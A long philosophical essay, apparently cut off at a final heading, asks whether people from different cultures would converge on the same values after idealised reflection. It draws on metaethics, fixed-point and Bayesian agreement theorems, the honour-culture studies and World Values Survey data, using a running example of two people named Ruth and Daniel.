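Street denies that even perfect reflection would have to lead everyone to the same values. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own evaluative attitudes. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends this view by discussing "ideally coherent eccentrics". One of them, invented by Parfit, cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will hate it when it comes.

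Gibbard described another eccentric, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He wants this because he knows exactly what suffering is like.

Parfit thought that the man in the first example was plainly irrational. Street argues that if we fill in the details so that such a person is coherent, we have no grounds for saying he is mistaken. One could object that the first man is not coherent, because on Monday he pays to move a pain to Tuesday and on Tuesday he would pay far more to be rid of it. That objection does not apply to Caligula, whose aim stays the same from day to day.

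A realist will say that Caligula has a strong reason to stop and fails to see it. But in the example, Caligula has not contradicted himself or missed an ordinary fact, so a realist can accept the limited conclusion that coherence and non-moral information do not determine a person's values. Hubin reaches the same conclusion about two people, one who wants others to flourish for its own sake and one who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. He sees no reason to think that deliberation would ever bring their values together.

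Street also uses the variety of coherent outlooks to attack realism. According to Chappell's *Knowing What Matters*, Street argues that natural causes shaped our moral intuitions and the moral facts played no part, so it would be a "striking coincidence" if our moral beliefs were anywhere near the truth. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) replies that realists can explain why our moral faculties are reliable, though not with the kind of explanation Street demands. A realist might start from a claim we already accept, such as that pain is bad, and describe how evolution led us to believe it. This may be good enough against Caligula. But Ruth could start from the claim that parents come first and describe how her family taught her to see it, and Daniel could do the same with a claim about freedom.

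### How much humans have in common

Imaginary beings don't refute the Convergence Claim if we take it as a prediction about actual people. No anthropologist has reported a people who are indifferent to future Tuesdays. Ruth and Daniel both needed someone to feed them as babies, and both fear pain, want company and will grow old. If Street's eccentrics would never agree with us, that may be because they lack almost everything we share.

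Hubin gives two reasons why humans might converge even if reason does not compel them to. Human nature gives them similar desires to begin with, and they may be naturally inclined to seek agreement about norms. Even someone who enjoys other people's pain probably has other desires that could help change him.

Hubin remains very pessimistic, however, because similar people can also move apart. Suppose I want income tax to be slightly more progressive than you do. We both learn the facts and look for principles that would unify our other desires. Without either of us making a mistake, I end up wanting a radically egalitarian society and you end up wanting the government to leave the market alone. Similarly, Ruth might generalise from gratitude and conclude that people owe most to those who made their lives possible, while Daniel might generalise from independence and conclude that nobody has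 a duty they did not accept.

A footnote in the Forethought essay turns its comparison with two walkers into a model, treating each person's view as a point that wanders at random on a flat surface. If two people start at the same place and move independently, the expected distance between them after time *t* is

√2 × *c*√*t*,

where *c*√*t* is the expected distance of either one from the start. If *c* is one mile and we measure time in years, then after a century each will be about 10 miles from the start and they will be about 14 miles apart. After ten thousand years they will be about 141 miles apart.

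The result depends on the assumption that nothing pulls the walkers back. If both returned a tenth of the way to a common landmark each year before wandering, the gap would stop growing at about 3 miles. If they had started 50 miles apart, nearly all of that initial difference would disappear within the century. The landmark could be the moral truth for a realist, or, for an anti-realist, whatever human nature makes people care about once they understand it. We can't learn from the model whether there is such a pull or how strong it is.

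### The case against convergence under either view

Forethought's main argument is that most people with power are unlikely to both discover what makes the future good and pursue it, whether or not moral realism is true. This argument does not rely on random walks.

If moral realism is true, nothing ties the moral truth to what people want, so the truth could strike most of them as weird or even alien. Internalists think that anyone who believes an act is wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, people might prefer not to find out what morality demands. Externalists think that people can accept a moral claim without caring, in which case everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before. Forethought compares both cases to charity, where some people avoid lectures about their duty to give and others accept the duty but still don't give.

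The claim that the truth would seem alien is plausible but far from certain. The badness of pain, Parfit's favourite example of a normative truth, isn't strange at all. Many people once found it strange that a slave's interests count as much as a master's, but some of those who came to believe it risked their lives for it.

The internalist case also matters less for extrapolated values than for politics. By definition, someone in idealised reflection gains the knowledge, so she can't protect her present desires by refusing to learn. If internalism is true and Ruth learns that strangers' parents matter as much as her own, she will be moved at least a little. She might still refuse today to live by the values she would then have. This refusal is a reason to doubt that people would act on their extrapolated values, but it doesn't show that those values differ between people.

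The externalist case does threaten convergence directly. Ruth and Daniel could agree about what morality requires while valuing different things for their own sake. They would then make different choices, even though a poll of their moral opinions would show full agreement.

Now suppose that anti-realism is true. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, and people's preferences differ. Idealising subjectivism leaves more room for agreement, because the idealised versions of Ruth and Daniel might prefer the same things, but they would need to idealise in compatible ways. Forethought, which draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on the limits of idealised values, thinks that belief in one objectively correct process of idealisation is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of objective correctness that leads people to subjectivism. If people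 instead reflect in whatever way they each prefer, differences in both their starting values and their methods can lead them to different values.

Sobel's reply to Enoch weakens this part of the argument a little. A subjectivist has her own reason to want accurate information about her options, so she doesn't have to treat every feature of the process as a matter of preference. But Sobel doesn't say in his reply how she should weigh a strong intuition against a simple principle, which leaves many of the free parameters in place.

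Forethought imagines two people who have both become classical utilitarians and want to create as much pleasure as possible. They still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many no human has ever had. Forethought suggests that expecting shared human preferences to settle this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an enormous haystack. It also argues against the idea that everyone prefers experiences that attract them and dislikes those that repel them, because many people value hard exercise and sad films, and people also value experiences to which they feel no other attraction.

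The haystack is so large because Forethought assumed, in its previous essay, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. On that assumption, near-agreement is nearly worthless. But Ruth and Daniel only need to agree on much coarser questions, such as whether a good job abroad justifies leaving frail parents, and shared human needs might be enough for that. Forethought considers it unlikely that humans would converge with one another while aliens would not. That judgement is persuasive for questions about how to design galaxies, but it does not necessarily apply to family life.

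Forethought expects people with different values to eventually run out of improvements they all want, after which each side's best future would rule out the other's, as its health care example suggested. Ruth and Daniel would both welcome a cure for dementia. But if medicine kept all parents healthy to the end of their lives, Ruth might want families to live together and honour their elders, while Daniel might want everyone to be free of family obligations.

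But the same cure would remove the problem that divided them, since neither would have to choose between a career and a parent who needs washing and feeding. So technology can end some conflicts as well as expose others. Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who disagree than about convergence. Some of its readers expect that after reflection they would want other people's wishes met as well as their own. The essay compares this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

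### What each view predicts

Different forms of realism make different predictions. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, concentrates on robust realism, which holds that some normative truths neither depend on our attitudes nor reduce to natural facts. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts. Street has argued against them that another community's word for "good" could pick out a different property from ours, and that there would then be no standard independent of everyone's attitudes for judging whose sense is better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports that the philosopher Timothy Williamson replied by asking why both communities could not be stating mind-independent truths. Perhaps they could, but then Ruth and Daniel might both be right, in their own senses of "good", and still have no reason to choose alike.

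Anti-realism still permits convergence among similar minds. Nearly all humans like sugar because they have similar tongues, and they might come to share values because they have similar minds. An anti-realist who expects Ruth and Daniel to disagree needs a further premise about how deep cultural differences go.

| View | What it predicts for people from different cultures | What lasting disagreement would mean |
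|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | Moral beliefs converge if reflection reliably reaches the truth; motivation may not follow | Someone is mistaken, or the question has no precise answer |
| Naturalist realism | Beliefs can converge if their moral words pick out the same property | Someone is mistaken, or they mean different things and may both be right |
| Smith's view in 1994 | All desires converge, once we count tastes as circumstances | Nobody has any reasons for action |
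| Smith's view in 2024 | Desires to help and not to interfere converge; other desires need not | Nothing is wrong if it concerns how to live one's own life |
| Idealising subjectivism | Similar minds that reflect in similar ways may converge; nothing guarantees it | Different things are valuable relative to different people |
| Non-cognitivism (moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts) | Attitudes may converge if human nature and reflection push them the same way | People's attitudes conflict, even if they agree on every fact |
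| Error theory (moral judgements try to state truths, but none is true) | People may stop making moral claims and still come to want similar things | People want different things, and no moral truth favours either side |

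## Why the endpoint may depend on the starting point and the route

The walkers in Forethought's model moved at random, but people who reflect usually change their minds for reasons. We can model reflection as a rule that turns a person's present values into the values she would have after one more round of thinking. She then applies the rule to those new values, and so on. Suppose Ruth and Daniel use the same rule and never misapply it. Whether they come to agree depends on how the rule changes the distance between their values.

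### Two rules with different results

Banach's fixed-point theorem covers rules that shrink the distance between any two positions by at least a fixed proportion. Under such a rule, every starting position leads to the same endpoint.

Suppose the proportion is a tenth. Two people who start 100 units apart are at most 90 apart after one round, at most 81 apart after two, and practically together after a hundred. Each person's own steps shrink in the same way, so she settles down instead of drifting for ever. (The theorem assumes that the space of positions has no hole at the point where she would settle.) There can't be two endpoints, because the rule leaves each endpoint where it is, so the gap between them would never shrink as the rule requires. The proportion has to be fixed. If a gap shrank from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, then to 8.25, with each reduction half the one before, it would never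 get below 8.

A simple rule of this kind is "halve *x* and add 1", where *x* is a person's position on some scale of values. It halves every gap, and its endpoint is 2, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2. Compare it with the rule "1.5*x* minus 0.5*x*³":

| Round | First rule, from 0 | First rule, from 10 | Second rule, from 0.1 | Second rule, from −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
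| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 0.998 | −0.998 |

Two cultures that reflected by the first rule would converge, however far apart they began. Each round halves what people retain of their upbringing and adds the same 1 for everyone, so the difference between the cultures shrinks. People who start at 0 gain something they never had, so convergence doesn't require the subtraction account.

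Under the second rule, two cultures that began almost together would end up ten times as far apart. Positive numbers stand for a leaning towards parents' claims and negative numbers for a leaning towards a self-chosen life, with Ruth starting at 0.1 and Daniel at −0.1. Near zero the cubed term is tiny, so the rule multiplies each leaning by almost 1.5. As a leaning grows, the cubed term offsets more of this increase, until the leaning stops changing at 1 or −1. Zero is also an endpoint, but only for someone who starts exactly there.

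People might reflect like this if they interpreted hard cases in light of what they already care about, and then cared about it more. A defender of convergence could call that confirmation bias, and it would be if Ruth were treating her own interpretation as new evidence about the nursing home. But when she is working out what to care about, it is less obvious that she has made an error.

Under this rule, how far apart two people start is a poor guide to whether they will end up in the same place. People who start at 0.1 and 0.9 both end at 1, although they start four times as far apart as Ruth and Daniel.

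The order of events can matter too. Suppose a single year abroad moves Ruth 0.2 towards independence. If she goes before she starts reflecting, she drops from 0.1 to −0.1 and ends at −1 with Daniel. If she reflects for eight rounds first, the year abroad takes her from 0.998 to about 0.8, and she drifts back to 1. Under the first rule, the timing would not change where she ends up.

These examples show only that two people can apply the same method perfectly and still end up far apart, or start far apart and end up in the same place. They aren't evidence about real people, because real values don't lie on a line and anyone can write a rule that has one endpoint or many.

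### What the agreement theorems prove

Some theorems seem to support a stronger conclusion than this. They concern Bayesians, idealised reasoners who assign a probability to every claim and revise it by the laws of probability as they learn. A Bayesian's probabilities before she sees the evidence are called her prior, and her probabilities afterwards are called her posterior.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In one of his examples, two people initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts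 it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge, grouped by what the first person might have observed. Her posterior for the event must be the same in every group, or it would not be common knowledge, so it equals the event's probability across all the situations together. The same reasoning applies to the second person's posterior when the situations are grouped by what the second person might have observed. Because both people started from the same prior, that probability is the same for both, and so their posteriors are equal.

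Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with the same prior can, with high probability, agree to within a margin ε by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, and sometimes fewer. This upper limit stays the same however much each of them knows. Aaronson had expected to find, roughly, that real people disagree because they don't have long enough to talk, but he concludes that the doubtful assumption is the shared prior. He argues that when five-year-olds listen to a Sunday school teacher, the lessons partly set their priors, and the children are not updating a common prior over all possible religions.

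Aumann also had doubts about this assumption. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann observed that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree strongly. This might count against Harsanyi's argument, but they may disagree because each suspects the other of bias.

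David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who watch the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future, even if their priors differ, as long as they agree at the start on which events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). If Daniel is certain that a coin is fair and Ruth suspects that it is loaded, a thousand heads in a row will convince her that it is loaded and leave him still expecting heads half the time. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a one-sided version. If Daniel's prior allows for everything that Ruth's does, Ruth should be certain that their forecasts will merge, though Daniel need not be.

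Ideal Bayesians may need endless evidence to reach agreement, and Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a finite amount can push them apart. Suppose two polling experts are forecasting an election. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to the other. The first expert gives the four candidates chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. The experts therefore put the first party's chances of winning at 5/12 and 7/12 respectively. Then both learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers its chances to 1/3, while the second thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises them to 2/3. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between their estimates has doubled from 1/6 to 1/3.

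Even if Ruth and Daniel met every condition, they would agree only about probabilities. They could assign the same chance to every possible outcome, including how Ruth's mother would feel on each day of the next ten years, and still give filial duty weights of 0.7 and 0.4. Bayesian theory treats what a person expects and what she wants as separate inputs to her decisions, and the theorems apply only to what she expects.

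A moral realist has a possible way round this. If "grown children owe their parents care" is true or false, people can assign it a probability, and they might then reach agreement about it as they would about a coin. But Ruth and Daniel would need either the same prior over moral claims, which comes close to assuming the realist's conclusion, or a stream of observations that bear on those claims. Moral intuitions might serve as such observations, but people disagree about what intuitions indicate. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence polarises two people over a claim when the one who doubts the claim more thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is false, and the other thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true. Suppose mothers in Ruth's country shame daughters who leave. Ruth thinks people feel shame about real wrongs, while Daniel thinks parents with a real claim on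 their children would not need to shame them. The shaming therefore makes Ruth more confident that grown children owe their parents care, and Daniel more doubtful.

### Choosing the procedure

So far Ruth and Daniel have been given a rule. Joe Carlsmith, whose work Forethought draws on, asks where an idealising subjectivist could get such a rule. He had been inclined to accept idealising subjectivism, but came to doubt it when he tried to spell it out.

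Carlsmith starts with a robot whose programmers have written the goal "maximise paperclips" into it. We can give the robot more knowledge and check that it still has the same goal. Humans have no such written goal. They have conflicting desires, habits and judgments, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. On this view, Ruth's true values are whatever the right idealisation procedure produces, so we can't test a procedure by asking whether it has preserved them.

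Giving someone all the information, which seems the most neutral procedure, corrects ordinary mistakes. For example, a man might devote himself to a robot dog because he thinks it is conscious. But if Ruth can't learn from facts what to want for its own sake, then knowing all of them won't show her how to resolve a conflict between two things she already wants. The procedure needs further features, such as calm, empathy or a preference for simple principles, and these need to be justified. Anyone who requires calm, for instance, has to explain why people judge better when they are calm than when they are passionate.

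The order in which a person receives information may also affect where her reflection ends. She might follow a new partner to another city, read the partner's favourite philosopher and pick up the politics of the partner's friends. In idealised reflection she would eventually read other people's favourite philosophers too, but the first might still affect what she made of the rest. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing a falsehood or a bad inference. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may well regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it helped her understand what matters. A subjectivist can't appeal to an independent truth about value to decide which of her two opinions is right.

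No human brain could hold all the information that ideal reflection requires. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which are probably not conscious, and it can't explain to him why they matter. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but it warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. He knows that he would agree if he were enlarged in the same way, but he doesn't know whether that is a reason to trust it. Similarly, what an ant would want after becoming a god seems a poor guide to what is good for the ant.

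People could choose their own procedures, but it is unclear which of their attitudes they should rely on to choose. If Ruth relies on her present attitudes, they may conflict about this as they do about other questions, and any mistakes in them go uncorrected. If she relies on her idealised attitudes, we have to ask which idealisation produced them. Requiring that she endorse the procedure afterwards excludes very little, because a process that turned her into a paperclip maximiser could leave her delighted with it. There is also no natural place to stop checking. If ten copies of Ruth should think about each step for a thousand years, it is unclear why a hundred copies shouldn't think about it for a million.

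Carlsmith allows that these procedures might all lead to the same result, which would make the choice between them unimportant. He also thinks a person's many idealised selves could agree on a good deal. For example, none of the plausible ones would want to spend life eating bricks. He considers it an empirical question whether people would converge, but guesses that the outcome is fairly sensitive to where someone starts. He ends up treating idealised selves as advisers, because at some point a person has to decide what to value, and she can't settle that by appealing to what she would have decided in other circumstances.

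These arguments undermine one reason for expecting Ruth and Daniel to converge, which is that there is a single correct way to idealise anybody and so both would go through the same process. They don't show that the two would diverge, and they don't affect robust realism, because a realist can judge procedures against the moral truth.

### One adviser or too many

Full information accounts apply a narrower version of the idea to what is good for a single person. On such an account, what is good for Ruth is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the ideal behind this as a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in how each possible life looks to the person living it.

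Rosati raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that the fully informed adviser may care about things that the actual person doesn't. For example, to know how a tactless man's remarks hurt his friends, his adviser has to empathize with them. If the man has no empathy, he may not see why the adviser's wishes should matter to him.

Her second objection is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and one has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate each life from the inside. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character, and so would have no basis for preferring one. Ruth's adviser would have to feel the pull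 of duty as her grandmother did and the pull of independence as Daniel does, and then rank the two from neither person's point of view.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't affect accounts that require only as much information as the person could take in. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information against the related charge that it ignores people's ideals about what kind of person to be. He replies that those ideals are part of a person's motivations, like any others. Both replies support the account as a theory of what is good for one person. They give less support to convergence, because people raised in different cultures have different ideals and can take in different information.

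Another philosopher, Horne, suspects that each person has too many ideal advisers, meaning fully informed and coherent versions of themselves. Horne imagines an environmentalist who also wants good health, close relationships and interesting work. Her ideal self might be a conservationist on a remote island, an investment banker who funds green technology, or a violent eco-terrorist. These selves all start from the same desires, but some would find others disgusting.

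Horne objects to breaking the tie by picking the ideal self who most resembles the actual person, because several may be equally close and because resemblance is an odd criterion when idealising was meant to correct that person's mistakes. The ideal selves could also vote, perhaps by ranking the options and adding up points. Horne thinks some voting system might produce an answer, but that the actual person could seldom work it out and might have no reason to care about it, since the selves on the winning side could have contradictory reasons.

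Horne's own solution is that a person should do what one particular ideal self would want her to do, namely the one she would put in charge if she could survey them all. This leaves the choice to the uninformed and inconsistent person whose failings made idealisation necessary, but Horne answers that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so she can't choose one who isn't. The solution depends on her having a definite preference among them. If her choice would vary with something as trivial as the weather, it would again be unclear which ideal self she should follow.

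This is an attractive answer for one person, but it makes agreement between two people from different cultures less likely, because it lets their present selves make the final decision. Ruth would probably appoint someone her grandmother would recognise, and Daniel would not.

### Elders, scripture, argument and experience

Cultures differ over whom or what to trust as well as over what to value. Suppose four people consider whether a daughter may leave her frail parents for a job abroad. Ruth consults her elders, who remember what became of the families whose daughters left. Her neighbour studies scripture, and reads the commandment to honour one's parents together with centuries of commentary on it. Daniel, who reflects by trying out ways of living, suggests spending six months in each place. His colleague trusts only arguments, and looks for a principle that would treat sons and daughters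 alike.

Under idealised reflection, each of them would know everything the others know. Ruth would have heard the colleague's arguments, and Daniel would have read the commentaries. They could still disagree about how much the arguments and the commentaries should count.

In the models, they use different rules. Daniel's is "halve *x* and add 1", as before, and Ruth's is "halve *x* and add 3". Both rules satisfy the condition in Banach's theorem, so each leads to a single endpoint from any starting point, which is 2 for Daniel and 6 for Ruth. If both began in agreement at 4, they would be 2 units apart after one round and end up 4 apart. The theorem guarantees a shared endpoint only if everyone applies the same rule.

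Ruth and her colleague may struggle to agree on which method is best, because each would use their own method to decide. If Ruth asks her elders whom to trust, they will probably recommend elders, while her colleague will want to see an argument. But people who use a method faithfully sometimes find fault with it. Elders quarrel, and may send young people to someone who has lived elsewhere. Readers of a sacred text may find in it the advice to seek wise counsel. Someone who relies on experience may learn from it that he usually ignores good advice.

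Track records help when claims can be checked. If the elders predicted that paid nurses would neglect old people, and the nurses turn out to be kind, Ruth has a reason to trust her elders less about nurses. She can't use a track record to decide how far to trust them about what matters more than a career, because the four would have to agree on the right answer before they could count anyone's mistakes.

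Giving each method a quarter of the weight is another rule that people could dispute, even though it sounds fair. The neighbour could ask why several scriptures have to share one quarter.

### Small steps

People can begin with a modest improvement they already endorse and let their slightly wiser selves choose the next one, without settling the whole procedure in advance. Ruth might get some sleep, find out what care her parents need and spend a month where nobody is pressing her for an answer. She would then be better placed to decide whether to consult her elders or read the colleague's arguments. Carlsmith considers this a reasonable process for a person to defer to.

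It deals with some of the worst cases. Ruth never has to obey a mind the size of a galaxy, because she can stop while she still understands what she is becoming. She can ask a friend to read the dangerous novel first. Ruth, Daniel, the neighbour and the colleague would probably start in much the same way, since each wants to be rested, safe and well informed.

But small steps can still take two people far apart. Under the second rule, each round moves Ruth and Daniel by less than 0.2, yet they finish almost 2 units apart. Each might approve of every step, but by the time Ruth approves the sixth, the first five have shaped the values she judges it by. She could require that her original self approve each step as well. That would keep her from drifting, but it would also rule out values she could come to appreciate only by changing, as Daniel did during his imagined twenty years in her country.

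Once Ruth and Daniel have taken the easy steps of dealing with exhaustion, danger and missing facts, they also have to decide what kind of reflection comes next, and they disagree about it. They could take only the steps that both endorse, but they would have to stop when, say, Daniel proposed a year away from all relatives and Ruth refused. Any difference between them at that point would remain.

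## What evidence there is from fieldwork, surveys and deliberation

Nobody has observed idealised reflection, so researchers study stand-ins for it. Some look for moral disagreements that no mistake seems to explain. Others track whether countries' values grow more alike as people become richer and better educated. Still others examine what happens when people discuss a question together or spend a career studying ethics. The people in these studies had far less time and information than idealised reflection would give them, and most were under pressures that it would remove.

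### Disagreements that no obvious mistake explains

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, because existing studies rarely recorded how much of a moral disagreement came from different beliefs about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes one case from this work. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the lack of objection, but his informants didn't believe that animals feel no pain, or that animals that suffer are rewarded in the afterlife. He concluded that Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

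John Doris and Alexandra Plakias later applied the same kind of test to other disagreements. Philosophers who expect convergence usually say that people disagree because they have the facts wrong, favour their own interests or reason badly. Doris and Plakias take an actual disagreement and ask whether any of these explanations fits it. If none does, the disagreement might persist even if people corrected their mistakes. This isn't certain, because researchers can rule out only the mistakes they think of.

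The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that every practice has a meaning specific to its setting, so we can't be certain that a Hopi and a visitor are judging the same thing. Doris replies, in the encyclopedia entry he co-wrote, that this would also rule out evidence that cultures agree. That seems right, but Brandt's case has a simpler weakness. An informant's remark that nobody objects doesn't show that anyone had thought about the practice and approved of it. People in a town that lives off factory farming might say the same without having thought about it.

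Doris and Plakias rely more on research from the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that many white southerners belong to a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass looks weak. They trace it to herders from remote parts of Britain who settled in the South. Herds are easy to steal, and where no officials could stop thieves, a man protected his living by being known to retaliate. The attitude has lasted even though the South now has police and almost no herding.

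Nisbett and Cohen tested this by writing to hundreds of employers in the name of a hardworking 27-year-old with one criminal conviction. In one version of the letter, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar about sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the man who had killed someone, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike. Their similar treatment of the thief makes it unlikely that southerners were simply politer or more forgiving of all crimes.

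In a second experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples before and after walking down a narrow corridor, where a man working for the researchers bumped into some of them and insulted them. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85 per cent in insulted southerners and 35 per cent in insulted northerners. It rose by about 40 per cent in both southerners and northerners who were not insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14 per cent in insulted southerners and 5 per cent in insulted northerners. The experiment measured immediate reactions, and a southerner who reacted strongly could still believe, on reflection, that he ought to walk away.

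The letters are therefore better evidence, and the difference they show is hard to attribute to factual disagreement, self-interest or poor reasoning. Northern and southern employers would presumably agree that the dead man had insulted the applicant. A southern employer gains nothing by excusing a stranger's crime, and nobody has shown that southerners' reasoning is defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tentatively concludes that the difference might well persist under ideal conditions. It adds that northern and southern Americans have much in common, so if they would not converge, there is little reason to expect peoples who share much less to do so.

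### Are these disagreements the result of reflection?

The test checks for factual error, partiality and irrationality, but not for unexamined custom, which is also an error on the subtraction account. A code of honour that persists after the herds it protected are gone seems a good example of such a custom. An employer who had asked himself why an insult should matter so much might have written a different reply.

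Fitzpatrick develops this reply in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). He uses a psychological model in which children absorb the norms around them without noticing, and those norms later produce quick, emotional judgments. People often can't explain these judgments. For example, they may immediately condemn consensual incest between siblings but find no principle that explains why. Fitzpatrick argues that the participants in these studies were probably reporting judgments of this kind. Such judgments are the starting point in Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, so we can't tell from a difference in two groups' judgments whether the groups would still differ after using the method.

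This is a good defence of the possibility of convergence, and Fitzpatrick claims only that his opponents have more work to do. But it also weakens evidence on his own side. He mentions John Mikhail, who found striking similarities across cultures in judgments about battery, the crime of unlawfully touching or hitting someone. If those judgments were quick and unreflective too, they can't show that people would agree after reflection.

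Other critics doubt that the employers disagreed at all. According to the encyclopedia, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that northerners and southerners differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult. Brian Leiter suggests that southerners may just be more willing to forgive it. Either could be true, but a difference of degree can still affect what people do. It could lead one employer to hire the applicant and another to throw his letter away.

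Fraser and Hauser think another study is stronger evidence. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser asked people in rural Mayan communities in Chiapas, Mexico, to compare causing a harm with failing to prevent the same harm. The villagers judged the two equally bad, while Mayan people in a nearby urban area and Western internet users judged causing the harm substantially worse. This is a clear difference in moral judgment, but since the urban Maya agreed with the internet users, it seems to depend on something about village life that can change within one people.

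The study closest to Ruth and Daniel's disagreement used a story about a magistrate and a mob. Someone has committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence, and a riot will kill many people unless the authorities punish somebody at once. The authorities don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. American undergraduates of European descent tended to say this was wrong. Chinese undergraduates tended to say it was right, and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. Both groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

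According to Fitzpatrick, both groups seem to value individual liberty and community harmony but differ over how to trade one against the other. He suggests that lasting disagreement of this sort is less troubling for moral realism. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, rejects a related defence, which holds that people in such disputes share the same moral values. Even if the groups do share values, that doesn't help us forecast their extrapolated values. Ruth and Daniel also share their values, but one goes abroad and the other stays at home because they disagree about the trade-off.

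### Whether countries are growing apart

Psychologists can compare a few groups closely, but they usually study each group only once. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981, so researchers can use it to track how answers change over time.

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker analysed the first three rounds of the World Values Survey, which covered 65 societies. They found that economic development went with more tolerant, trusting and secular values, but that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past still influenced a society's values. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, quotes Inglehart's description of societies moving on "parallel trajectories", which means that their values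 can change in the same direction without necessarily getting closer together.

Inglehart's later work with Christian Welzel places countries on a map with two axes. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), these axes account for about 71 per cent of the variation between societies, and results from one round of the survey correlate at above 0.9 with those from the next. This correlation shows that countries' relative positions are stable, but it doesn't rule out convergence. If every country moved halfway towards the average, the correlation would be 1, even though the gaps between countries had halved.

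Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined whether the gaps between countries' values are shrinking, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and, for each question, calculated the standard deviation of the countries' averages, which measures how widely they spread. The spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience.

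In the survey's first round in each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round for each, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did, so the gap reversed direction and grew from 7 points to 31.

The survey has added countries over the years, and a more varied set of countries would make values look more spread out even if nobody had changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev checked for this by following 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries also moved apart after the 1990s, but the spread did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven questions where answers diverged most, the spread increased most clearly in the first five rounds and then levelled off.

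This pattern fits the new-differences account, but it also fits Schmidt's suggestion that some societies change later than others. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 20 to 80 per cent everywhere, but starts to rise thirty years later in half of the countries. The gap between the two groups would first widen, then hold steady, and finally close. Forty years of data might cover only the first two stages.

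Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, although both places moved in the same direction and Hong Kong ended slightly below where Canada had begun. It is hard to tell whether Hong Kong is a generation behind or will settle at a lower level. Delay explains Pakistan less well, because support for obedience rose there while it fell in Australia.

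### What later analyses add

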